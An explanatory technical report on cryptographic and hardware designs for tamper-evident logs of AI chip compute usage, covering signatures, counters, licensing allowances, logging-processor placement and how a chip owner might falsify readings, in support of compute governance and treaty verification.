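# Cryptographic designs for tamper-evident append-only compute usage logs

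## What a compute usage log is and whom it must convince

A compute usage log records how much work an AI accelerator has done. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Each entry records how many operations one chip performed over a period of time. In an append-only log, new entries go at the end and old ones stay unchanged. The log is tamper-evident if changing, removing or reordering an entry leaves a trace that a checker can find.

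Data centres already keep usage records for billing and maintenance, and the company that keeps them can edit them at will. A tamper-evident log is meant for a harder case, in which the party under scrutiny, called the log owner, owns the chip, the server and the disks that hold the log. The verifier is the outside party that checks the log, such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner.

### Why anyone wants such a log

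Some governments have set rules that depend on amounts of computation. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single arithmetic steps) is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must provide risk assessments and incident reports. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting duties for large training runs and large computing clusters, until a second order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys these rules and finds that they rely on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. The US Chip Security Act is not yet law, but Senator Tim Scott cleared it on 3 December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported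 chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so it concerns where a chip is, not how much it computes.

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can act as a second witness because it already records chip-hours and power draw. A developer that owns its data centre has no such witness. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that says it uses 80% of its computing to serve users and 20% for training, while using the whole facility for one large training run. A developer might also present one long run as several unrelated short ones.

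A bare count of operations would not expose either lie, because the total would be the same if the developer were telling the truth. The count does give an upper bound on the compute used to train any one model. If all the chips a developer has access to performed fewer than 10^25 operations in a year, then no model trained on them in that year crossed the European threshold. Checking finer claims requires entries that also tie the work to particular data or models.

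The need for a convincing log is greater between states because they have no common cloud provider to ask. Ansari describes proposals for a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would stop chips after a fixed number of operations. Both depend on metering that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need.

### A fleet of 10,000 chips

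The example used throughout is a log owner who runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, the figure Petrie and Aarne use for Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU. Each chip makes one log entry a minute. Once an hour, someone the log owner does not control receives an anchor for each chip. An anchor is a copy of the log head, the short value that commits to every entry so far.

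| Quantity | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations in a minute (one entry) | 1.19 × 10^17 | 1.19 × 10^21 |
| Peak operations in an hour (one anchor to the next) | 7.13 × 10^18 | 7.13 × 10^22 |
| Entries a day | 1,440 | 14.4 million |
| Anchors a day | 24 | 240,000 |

At full speed, the fleet performs 10^25 operations in just under six days, if an 8-bit operation counts as a floating-point one. Real training runs well below peak speed; at 40% of peak, the same work would take about two weeks. A gap of a few days in the log is therefore large enough to hide a run that the law covers, while a missing minute accounts for about a hundredth of a percent of the threshold.

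### From the accelerator to the verifier

No commercial accelerator is known to ship with a complete log of this kind, so the path described below is a design based on general principles.

At 14:05, accelerator chip 417 finishes a minute in which it performed 4.8 × 10^16 operations, about 40% of its maximum. Circuits on the chip count the operations, or something outside the chip estimates the number, for instance from power draw. The logging processor, a small trusted processor on or beside the chip, then writes an entry containing the chip's identity, a sequence number, the period covered, the count, and a short value that ties the entry to the previous one. It signs the entry with a key that never leaves the processor.

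The log owner now controls the entry, which the owner's server writes to ordinary disks. One chip produces about half a million entries a year, but the logging processor does not have to keep them. Its protected memory needs to hold little more than the key and the current log head. At 15:00 the log head is sent out as an anchor. Months later the verifier asks for the log, checks the signatures, looks for gaps in the sequence numbers, recomputes the log head and compares it with the anchors. It adds up the work only after these checks, then compares the total with what the log owner declared.

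In this chain, cryptography protects only what comes after the signature. The reading is taken before that and depends on hardware, so if the reading is false, the signature protects a false number.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Petrie and Aarne use in their procedure for approving firmware updates, always gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier who holds a file's 32-byte hash can therefore recognise that exact file later and reject any other.

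Anyone can compute a hash, though, so a log owner who changes an entry can also replace its hash. A hash stored next to the entry on the owner's disk therefore detects only accidental changes. To detect deliberate changes by the owner, the verifier must already have the hash, or a key must protect it.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a log entry and a secret key. The logging processor and the verifier share the key, so the verifier can recompute the tag and check that it matches. If the log owner changes chip 417's entry from 4.8 × 10^16 operations to 1.2 × 10^16, the verifier will detect the edit because the old tag no longer matches and the owner cannot compute a new one without the key.

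MACs are fast and compact, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If one treaty partner accuses another using a MAC as evidence, the accused can claim that the accuser forged the entry, and a third party cannot tell who is right.

Digital signatures remove that difficulty by using a private key to make the signature and a public key to check it. In a small RSA example, the public key is the modulus 33 with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To sign an entry whose hash is 4, the logging processor computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16^3 = 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If the owner had swapped in an entry whose hash is 5, the check would fail.

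With a modulus this small, anyone could work out the private exponent by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA moduli have 600 digits or more, and factoring one is beyond any publicly known method on ordinary computers.

Signatures are the natural choice for a log that has to convince parties who distrust each other as well as the log owner. A regulator, a court and a rival state can all check the same signed entry without being able to forge one. MACs are still useful inside the machine, between components that already share a key.

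The verifier must also know that a given public key belongs to a genuine logging processor. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply a table of keys. For use between states, they suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table so that others can compare the tables.

### Tamper evidence and the log owner's powers

A tamper-proof device is one that nobody can alter. Policy papers often use the term, but no one has publicly shown hardware that can withstand a determined government. A tamper-resistant device is slow or expensive to alter. A tamper-evident device may be easy to alter but is hard to restore, like the seal on a medicine bottle.

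The log can only be tamper-evident, since it sits on the owner's disks and the owner can wipe them. The logging processor must also be tamper-resistant, because anyone who extracts its private key can sign any history they like. Petrie and Aarne also describe tamper-responsive enclosures, which detect a break-in and erase the keys or destroy the chip. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material, so that a state that attacks its own chips leaves traces inspectors can find later.

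The log owner's powers are wide:

- Software: it runs the host computer and can misreport anything the logging processor learns only from there.
- Power: it can switch a chip off at any moment, including the moment between a computation and its entry.
- Network: it can delay or drop an anchor on its way out.
- Storage: it can put back an older genuine copy of the log (rollback), remove the newest entries (truncation), or keep two versions for two verifiers (a fork).
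- Physical access: it has the hardware in its own building for years.

The design assumes that the log owner does not control the inside of the logging processor, the private key, or the anchors and public keys that others already hold. If any of these assumptions is false, the design fails. The assumption about the processor is weakest when the log owner is a state that helped design or make it. Ansari regards a backdoor planted during design or manufacture as a more serious threat from states than editing chips in a laboratory, because a backdoor would reach a whole production run, whereas editing chips one at a time does not scale to thousands.

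How much the log achieves also depends on whether its owner fears detection. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who do not mind being detected. Petrie and Aarne expect a covert company to limit the secret to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A covert state might assign hundreds of specialists to the effort, and an overt state thousands.

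A tamper-evident log is useful against covert owners but does very little against overt ones. An overt owner can break the logging processor and keep computing, and the verifier learns only that the entries have stopped. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use, and call for tampering to disable the chip only where the owner has made promises about future use.

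Scale also makes cheating harder for the covert owner. To bring a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations under the European threshold, the owner in the example has to hide a sixth of the work. If every chip did an equal share, the owner must falsify the complete logs of about 1,700 of the 10,000 chips, or a smaller part of the logs of many more. Physical tampering on that scale is hard to hide from inspectors who pick machines at random, but this difficulty would not apply to a software flaw that works on every chip at once.

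### The main proposals

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed logging what a chip was working on. In the scheme, as described by Ansari and by Petrie and Aarne, firmware on the chip takes a snapshot of its memory from time to time. The snapshot captures the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The firmware hashes the snapshot and either keeps the hash in secure hardware or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the snapshots.

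At an audit, inspectors choose a sample of chips, and the developer must produce snapshots that match the stored hashes, along with the code and data that lead from one snapshot to the next. The verifier can rerun part of the training from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. The stored hashes prevent the developer from later inventing a more innocent training history.

The drawback is that the auditors see the model. Zero-knowledge proofs would show compliance without revealing it, but they require too much computation at this scale, so Shavit proposed running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. He left a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work.

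Petrie and Aarne's own design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, moves the checking into the machine. A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator and a much simpler chip called the guarantee processor, which would be one form of logging processor. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It can then issue a signed certificate that, for example, a training run stayed below some limit, without giving the exact figure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want the design to be fully open source because the log owner fears that the device contains a backdoor for spying or sabotage.

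FlexHEG also addresses the problem that a bare count doesn't show which work went into which model. Each guarantee processor keeps a table of operation counts, with one row for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and sends the table with any data it passes on. The receiver adds any rows it lacks and, where both tables have a row for the same chip, keeps the higher count.

The separate rows prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With one row per chip, the sum is the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the table would take up about 30 megabytes for a million sources, or about 0.3 megabytes for the fleet of 10,000.

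Ansari sorts twenty such mechanisms by readiness. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspection are deployable now. Ansari rates on-chip metering of operations, training proofs like Shavit's, and flexHEG's verifiable claims as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power, so operations can only be estimated from it.

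Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Chip area is a smaller obstacle. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks across an H100. Each block has under 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of the chip's 80 billion.

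### What current GPUs lack

Much of the hardware a usage log needs already exists. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, a secret key fused in at manufacture, and a secure boot process that accepts only signed firmware. It lacks a protected route from the counters to the key. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current commercial GPUs, including the H100, offer no sealed logging. The log owner has privileged control of the host, and the paper reports that anyone with such control can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

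Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the machine's operator, does not close the gap. Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the mode's scope, and Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken it at low cost.

Newer monitoring software has a different purpose, which is to check where chips are. Since 30 November 2026, Nvidia has required emerging cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server telemetry and network delay to judge whether they are where they should be.

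## Choosing between a running total and a list of events

Chip 417's entry for 14:05 recorded one minute of work. The logging processor could instead have signed the chip's work counter, which is the total work the chip has done since it was new. Like a car's odometer, the counter only goes up. An itemised log has a separate entry for each event. An event can be an interval such as a minute, a job such as one customer's training run, or a kernel, a small program that the accelerator runs as a unit (one matrix multiplication, for example).

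Some server processors already keep running totals. Intel (2022) documents a "meter certificate" for Xeon processors whose owners unlock extra features by licence. It contains the processor's identity number, a counter of time spent powered on, and a counter for each licensed feature. The processor can sign a hash of the certificate. The counters measure time rather than work done. The certificate is a single reading rather than a log, because it has no sequence number and no hash of an earlier reading.

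### The fields of an entry

A work counter becomes a log once the logging processor signs readings at regular intervals and links each one to the previous one. The fields and sizes below are a design based on general principles.

| Field | Reading of a running total | Itemised entry |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | 16 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Sequence number | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Work | Total since first use, 12 bytes | Operations in this event, 12 bytes |
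| Time evidence | Time of reading, 8 bytes | Start and end, 16 bytes |
| Description | None | Hash of the job or kernel description, 32 bytes |
| Hash of previous entry | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Whole entry | 140 bytes | 180 bytes |

The device identity prevents the log owner from passing off an idle chip's log as a busy chip's. The times come from the logging processor's own clock, so they are evidence, but not proof, of when the work happened. The description is a hash because the owner may not want to reveal job names before an audit. The owner keeps the text and produces it at the audit. The hashed text should include random bytes, or anyone could find a short job name by hashing guesses.

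### Lost entries

Let one unit be 10^15 operations, so chip 417 usually performs 48 units a minute. Suppose its work counter reads 812,400 units at 14:00, 812,448 at 14:01 and 812,544 at 14:03, and a disk fault has destroyed the 14:02 reading. The verifier can subtract the 14:01 reading from the 14:03 reading to find that the chip performed 96 units in those two minutes, but can't tell how the work was split between them.

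In an itemised log, the same fault leaves two entries of 48 units with nothing between them. The sequence numbers show that an entry is missing, but not how much work it recorded. The chip can do at most 119 units in a minute, so the missing figure is between 0 and 119. The uncertainty grows with the number of missing entries. If a day's entries went missing for all 10,000 chips, the lost work could be anything from zero to 1.7 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the European threshold.

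A running total also gives the log owner little reason to delete old readings, because every later reading includes the same work. Deleting the newest readings hides work until another reading arrives. Neither design recovers work that the logging processor had not saved when the power failed.

### What a total leaves out

Between two hourly anchors, chip 417's counter rises by 2,880 units. The chip may have run at 40% of its peak for the whole hour, or it may have run at full speed for 24 minutes and then sat idle. It may have trained one model or run inference for twenty customers. More frequent readings narrow down the timing but don't show what the job was or who it was for.

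A running total is enough to check a limit on total computation. But checking how a developer divides its computing between serving users and training, or finding out what one customer of a cloud company did in March, requires log entries that name jobs.

The log owner may resist that much detail, since an itemised log exposes customers, schedules and methods. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and exporting them only after an incident. Alternatively, regulators could get access after a fixed delay, when the contents are less commercially sensitive. Both arrangements rely on the signatures and anchors to expose any rewriting in the meantime.

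### The width of the counter and the size of the log

A 64-bit counter can hold values up to about 1.84 × 10^19. At the example's peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, a counter that goes up by one for each operation fills up after about 2.6 hours and then wraps around to zero.

A verifier can correct for one wrap. If chip 417's counter shows 1.800 × 10^19 at 14:00 and 0.240 × 10^19 at 15:00, the verifier adds 1.845 × 10^19 to the second reading, subtracts the first, and gets 2.85 × 10^18 operations. This works only when the readings are less than 2.6 hours apart. After a day without readings, the same two values would fit ten different amounts of work, because the counter could have wrapped up to ten times. Lost readings could then make the total ambiguous, which would remove the main reason for choosing a running total.

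A wider register solves the problem. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for each chip's count, which would take more than a million years to fill at the same rate. Counting in larger units also works. Intel's counters are only 32 bits wide, but they last 136 years because they count seconds by default. A 32-bit counter of single operations would fill in about two microseconds at the example's peak rate.

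Larger units need careful rounding. If the logging processor keeps the exact total and rounds only the figure it reports, the error never exceeds one unit, however many readings there are. Rounding down the entries of an itemised log loses an average of half a unit per entry. With one entry a minute and units of 10^15 operations, the log would miss about 1% of chip 417's work. With one entry per kernel, at ten kernels a second, each kernel would do less than one unit of work and every entry would round down to zero.

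Another way around the problem is to count clock cycles, as *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes for a licensing scheme. Every AI chip can count its clock cycles, and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a 64-bit counter would take over 300 years to overflow. But a cycle spent waiting for data counts the same as a busy one, so the count gives the verifier only an upper limit on the chip's work. For a fleet running at 40% of peak, that limit would be 2.5 times the true figure.

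The size of an itemised log depends mostly on what counts as an event. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip runs 10 kernels a second and that each kernel needs a 1 KB description, which comes to 10 KB/s per chip and 1 GB/s for 100,000 chips. At that rate, the example's 10,000 chips would produce 8.6 TB a day, compared with 2 GB a day if the log stored a 140-byte reading from each chip every minute. The estimate is rough. Many GPU kernels finish in well under a millisecond, and at 1,000 kernels a second the itemised log would be a hundred times larger.

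Petrie and Aarne worry about these volumes because they consider a design in which every chip stores a copy of the whole cluster's record. With a million chips, that record would grow by 10 GB/s, faster than a solid-state drive can write. A usage log doesn't need those copies, since each chip's entries can go straight to the owner's disks. The volume still matters to the verifier, who must read the log, and to any logging processor that must hold its own entries for a while. Petrie and Aarne want room for months of logs on the device. Ninety days of kernel entries at their rate would take 78 GB per chip, compared with 18 MB for minute-by-minute readings.

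### Itemised entries that must add up

A hybrid design keeps both the detail and the total. Each entry describes one job and records the work counter's value at the end of it. The work done in the jobs must then add up to the rise in the counter.

Suppose the anchors for chip 417 fix the counter at 812,400 units at 14:00 and 815,280 at 15:00. For the hour between, the log owner produces these entries:

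| Sequence number | Job | Period | Work (units) | Counter at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,301 | A | 14:00–14:20 | 960 | 813,360 |
| 7,302 | B | 14:20–14:35 | 720 | 814,080 |
| 7,303 | D | 14:50–15:00 | 480 | 815,280 |

The counter rose by 2,880 units, but the jobs add up to 2,160, so 720 units, or 7.2 × 10^17 operations, are missing. The entries also show when the missing work happened. Job D did 480 units and ended with the counter at 815,280, so it must have started at 814,800, but job B ended at 814,080. The chip did the missing 720 units between 14:35 and 14:50, which matches its usual pace.

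The host computer describes jobs to the logging processor, and it never reported job C, so no entry was created and the sequence numbers have no gap. Sequence numbers can reveal only the loss of an entry that once existed. The counter also records undeclared work, provided it measures that work in the hardware, independently of the host.

The sums must match exactly or almost exactly. At 40% of peak, the fleet performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year. If the verifier accepted discrepancies of 1%, the owner could leave 2.5 × 10^24 operations unexplained, a quarter of the European threshold. With a 4% tolerance, the owner could hide an entire run of 10^25 operations. The logging processor should therefore read the same counter at the start and end of each job, so that the sums match exactly when the owner reports honestly. Work that belongs to no job, such as a hardware test, needs its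 own entry.

The listed events can add up to the running total even if their descriptions are false, as when an owner labels a training run as customer service. When two jobs share a chip at the same moment, one counter cannot divide the work between them, so the split depends on what the host reports. Comparing the sums also does not reveal a counter that reads low from the start.

Austria already requires something very similar for cash sales. BMF's *Registrierkassensicherheitsverordnung* (2015), the finance ministry's regulation on cash-register security, requires a signature on every receipt. The signature covers the register's identity, a consecutive number, the date and time, the amount, the running total of turnover and the previous receipt's signature. The register encrypts this total with a key that the shop gives to the tax authority. It also stores the total at the end of each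 month as a signed receipt for zero euros. The rule remains in use, and BMF's *Textgegenüberstellung* (2026) sets out a revision of its technical annex.

A cash register has an advantage over an accelerator because each customer leaves with a receipt that a tax inspector can compare with the shop's records. A cloud company's customers could similarly hold signed log entries, but a developer training its own model has no customer to give them to.

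### Resets, replacements and the first reading

The difference between two readings is meaningful only if the counter has not reset between them. In Petrie and Aarne's method for counting the operations behind a model, the count returns to zero each time the chip loses power, and the device picks a new 16-byte session identifier. This suits their purpose because losing power also erases the data on the chip, so earlier work can influence a later model only if someone loads its results back in.

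A usage log has to account for work done before a restart as well as after it. If session identifiers are not consecutive, a log owner could withhold an entire session without leaving a gap. The logging processor can prevent this by keeping the running total in protected memory across restarts. It could instead number its sessions consecutively, but the verifier would still need a final reading from each session. If a session ended without one, the verifier could assume that the chip ran at full speed from the last reading until the restart.

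Replacing a chip also starts a new counter, so the verifier has to add up the increase on each chip. Suppose chip 417 started at zero and fails with 900,000 units on its counter. Its replacement arrives with 21,000 units from factory tests and later reaches 121,000. The owner has used 900,000 units on the first chip and 100,000 on the second, for a total of 1,000,000. A verifier who read only the current chip's counter would get 121,000.

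The 21,000 units are the replacement's baseline, the first reading from which the verifier counts. A baseline need not be zero, so the verifier can also handle second-hand chips, but someone other than the log owner should witness the reading. If it is taken a month after installation, that month's work is included in the baseline and never counted. The manufacturer can make this work visible by signing a reading when the chip leaves the factory. Any difference between that reading and the first one on site is then work that needs an explanation.

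The Austrian regulation has procedures for each of these moments. A new register begins with a signed zero-euro receipt, which uses the register's identity in place of a previous signature. A shop that retires a register must produce a closing receipt, and one that loses a register to theft or failure must report the cause and the start of the outage. A compute log could follow the same procedures. If a chip failed before giving a closing reading, the verifier could also ask to keep it, because an owner who falsely claimed a failure could go on using the chip without a log.

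### Allowances that count down

A counter can also count down. In a licensing scheme, a regulator grants a chip an allowance of work, and the chip subtracts the work it does until none is left. Petrie's 2024 design does this in firmware, the low-level software built into the chip. Each licence is a small signed file containing the permitted number of clock cycles, the chip's identity and a licence number. The chip checks that the signature is valid and the identity matches its own, and accepts only a licence number higher than any it has used before. It then stores that number in protected memory, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts counting down. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. Petrie's example licence, for 10^15 cycles, would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

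Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the allowance into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks each control a simple but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. A block's allowance is zero at power-on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one for each operation the block authorises. While the allowance is zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working. To get a licence, the block generates a new random number for the regulator to sign, so an old licence can't be reused.

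If a power loss erases an allowance, the owner loses whatever was left of it, which Petrie counts as a drawback of the 2024 design. Erasing a running total instead benefits the owner, because it removes the record of past work. An allowance can therefore be kept in ordinary memory, but a running total needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot alter.

An allowance on its own is a poor record of use. The log owner cannot edit the regulator's list of licences, but the list records only how much work the regulator permitted. If the regulator licensed the example fleet to run at full speed all year, the licences would allow 6.2 × 10^26 operations, while the fleet performed only 2.5 × 10^26. The owner of a chip with the 2024 design could also save up licences and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes requiring proof that the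 chip has used its old licences before it gets more. A signed work counter could provide that proof, because the regulator could check that the count had risen by the amount of the last licence.

Proposals differ on what happens when the count reaches zero. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have the chip shut down or slow severely, and Ansari describes a scheme in which the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed. In either case, an owner who cuts contact with the regulator soon runs out of licensed work, whereas a chip that only keeps a log can keep computing after its readings stop arriving. An honest owner with a broken network connection would also run out, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

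## Getting counter readings into signed entries

A running total and an itemised log both start with a number read from hardware. An entry's signature proves which logging processor signed the number, but not that the number is correct.

A reading passes through a counting circuit, a register, an on-chip bus, firmware and a buffer before the logging processor signs it. The log owner may be able to interfere at each step. Most of the protections described here come from general principles.

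### From the counting circuit to the signature

The counting circuit sits beside the arithmetic units and adds to a count whenever they carry out an instruction. An instruction that multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices and adds the result to a third takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, so the circuit would add 8,192. On a GPU, the circuit has to cover the tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication. Monfared and colleagues cite workload studies in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models, so a counter on the general-purpose cores alone would miss nearly all of these operations.

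The log owner could also suppress the count if software can switch the circuit off, or if the chip has a number format that the circuit ignores. Ansari considers today's performance counters the weakest basis for metering because they were designed for debugging and left open to firmware interfaces. A counting circuit for a usage log should have no off switch and cover every format the chip can multiply in.

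The count accumulates in a register, a small store on the chip. Engineers often use the host driver, the software through which the server controls the accelerator, to set a performance counter to zero before a test. A log owner could do the same just before each log reading. A write-locked register prevents this because only the counting circuit can change its value. The driver can still read the register, so engineers can measure a test by subtracting the reading before it from the reading after it. The register clears only when the chip loses power. If its value falls while the power is on, the logging processor should sign a fault entry instead of recording zero work.

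A chip has many such registers. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 streaming multiprocessors, the main processing units of a GPU, according to Petrie and Aarne. If each unit keeps its own count and one count is missing, the total is about 0.5% too low. Across the example fleet, that error would hide about 1.3 × 10^24 operations a year, an eighth of the European threshold. The logging processor should therefore accept a total only when every unit has supplied a reading.

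The reading then travels over a bus, a set of wires that parts of the chip use to exchange data. On a shared bus, a part under the owner's control could answer in the register's place or repeat an old reading. A private bus connects only the registers and the logging processor, so no other part can send data over it.

Some accelerators consist of several chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package. Wires between chiplets are easier to reach than wires inside one, so the private bus also needs authentication. The manufacturer can give each chiplet a key that it shares with the logging processor. The chiplet sends its identity, a reading number and the count, along with a MAC over all three. The logging processor can use the reading numbers to detect a repeat, such as 5,210 arriving twice, or a gap, such as 5,212 following 5,210. A delayed reading would still have the right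 number, so the logging processor should also time each reply with its own clock and sign an entry whenever a reply is late.

Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts and authenticates data together, for links between accelerators. It would also work between chiplets. However, each message needs a different number, and a single repeat could let an attacker work out the key. A chiplet whose message numbers restart at each power-up therefore needs a new key each time.

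Firmware in the logging processor turns the readings into an entry. Anyone who replaced the firmware could have it sign any figure they liked. Secure boot guards against this by rejecting unsigned code, and attestation lets the verifier check which version is running. However, Petrie and Aarne report that disturbing the supply voltage can make some devices accept unsigned code despite secure boot. A common defence is to repeat important checks and compare the results.

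A finished entry may have to wait in a buffer to be signed. If the buffer is in the server's memory, or in accelerator memory that the driver can write to, the owner can edit or delete the entry before it is signed. The buffer should therefore be inside the logging processor.

Many security chips will sign data that the host sends them. If the log key could be used this way, the owner could get a genuine signature on a made-up entry. The log key should therefore sign only entries that the logging processor has built from its own readings, and the host should have no command that uses the key for anything else.

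### On the die, on the board or in the network interface

The number of these steps the verifier has to worry about depends on where the logging processor sits. It can sit on the die, which is the silicon that does the computing, on the circuit board that holds the die, or at the network interface, which connects the server to the rest of the data centre.

| Position | Observes directly | Gets from other parts | What the verifier must trust |
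|---|---|---|---|
| On the die | Operation counts and memory | What happens to data outside the chip | The chip's designer and factory |
| On the board | Power draw | Operation counts | The accelerator's firmware and the wiring to it |
| In the network interface | Data passing between servers | Operation counts, and traffic within a server | The accelerator's firmware, and that data has no other way out |

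A logging processor on the die can read the registers over private wires, and changing a signal inside a chip takes advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. It is also harder to divert chips before the logging processor is added, because it is made from the same manufacturing pattern as the rest of the chip. Existing chips may already contain suitable processors. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small control cores, some of which run a system processor with access to the whole GPU.

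Those cores are part of a closed design, so outsiders cannot easily check what they do. Reprogramming them would require the manufacturer's help. A purpose-built processor could have an open design, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips containing one would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development.

The counting could also be spread across the die. Petrie suggests that an on-chip microcontroller could handle communication for the thousands of security blocks in the off-switch design. If those blocks also kept usage counts, the same microcontroller could collect them. To use a chip without authorisation, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ansari considers this redundancy a strength, but points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip and have no single protective boundary. A single guarantee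 processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole scheme fails if that processor fails.

The management controller is the natural place on the board to collect readings, since it already monitors the server's power use. Some servers have it on a replaceable module, so a third party could supply a trusted version without redesigning the accelerator. But the controller is off the main data path, which makes its readings easier to falsify, and it can get an operation count only by querying the accelerator. A plug-in card might read the accelerator's memory directly, but the data would pass through other components that a sophisticated owner could tamper with, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently blocks such reads.

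Power is the only quantity the board can measure itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a few ordinary electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre. Precise readings for each chip may require a redesigned server, with a measuring device between every chip and its power supply. The verifier also has to know the chip's efficiency to estimate the number of operations from the energy used.

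Suppose chip 417 uses 38,400 joules in a minute. That is enough for 4.8 × 10^16 operations at 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, but only 3.84 × 10^16 at 1 picojoule each. A verifier who cannot tell which figure applies could underestimate the work by 20%. Across the whole fleet, a 20% error comes to 5 × 10^25 operations a year, five times the European threshold. Power is therefore too imprecise to serve as the work counter, but it can be used to detect a counter that reads far too low. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to falsify without physical changes to the hardware.

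The network interface can monitor how work on different servers fits together. Petrie and Aarne favour it for retrofitting, since a data centre can replace the interface with one from another manufacturer, but it is a poor place for a work counter. On an H100, the links to neighbouring accelerators carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. The network interface does not handle traffic on the faster links, so a job that fits within one server could run for weeks almost unobserved. Even when the interface handles the data, it must still get the operation count from the accelerator's counters, code or power use.

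A guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that checking one streaming multiprocessor on a Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. This would catch a developer who declared one calculation and ran another, but would miss work the developer never declared.

For a usage log, the best arrangement is a logging processor on the die and a separate power meter on the board, because the owner would then have to falsify two measurements that depend on different parts. Until such chips exist, Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules where the cloud provider cooperates, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for uses that need more assurance.

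### The interval before protection

Even an accurate reading is vulnerable to tampering from the time it is taken until the logging processor protects it. Researchers call this interval the tamper window, and most of what they know about it comes from the logs of ordinary computers.

Linux can record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, puts each record in a queue, and a separate program later stores it. Many secure logging systems added cryptographic protection only at that later point. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder with full control of the computer could remove records while they were still in the queue. The log then still passed its checks, because the missing records had never been protected.

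Paccagnella and colleagues found that an event took 25 to 250 milliseconds to reach the log. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, later measured 1 to 10 seconds for Linux's standard logger, auditd, under heavy load. They also timed three published attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, and each took 8 to 15 milliseconds. An intruder could therefore gain full control before the first trace of the attack was safe.

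Paccagnella and colleagues responded with KennyLoggings, in which the kernel computes a MAC for each event record as it creates the record, before putting it in the queue. It uses a new key for every record, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot forge earlier ones. The extra step takes 340 nanoseconds. But all the processor's cores share one sequence of keys, so they have to take turns. As the number of simultaneous tasks rose, the added delay on a very small read grew from about 20% to 48%.

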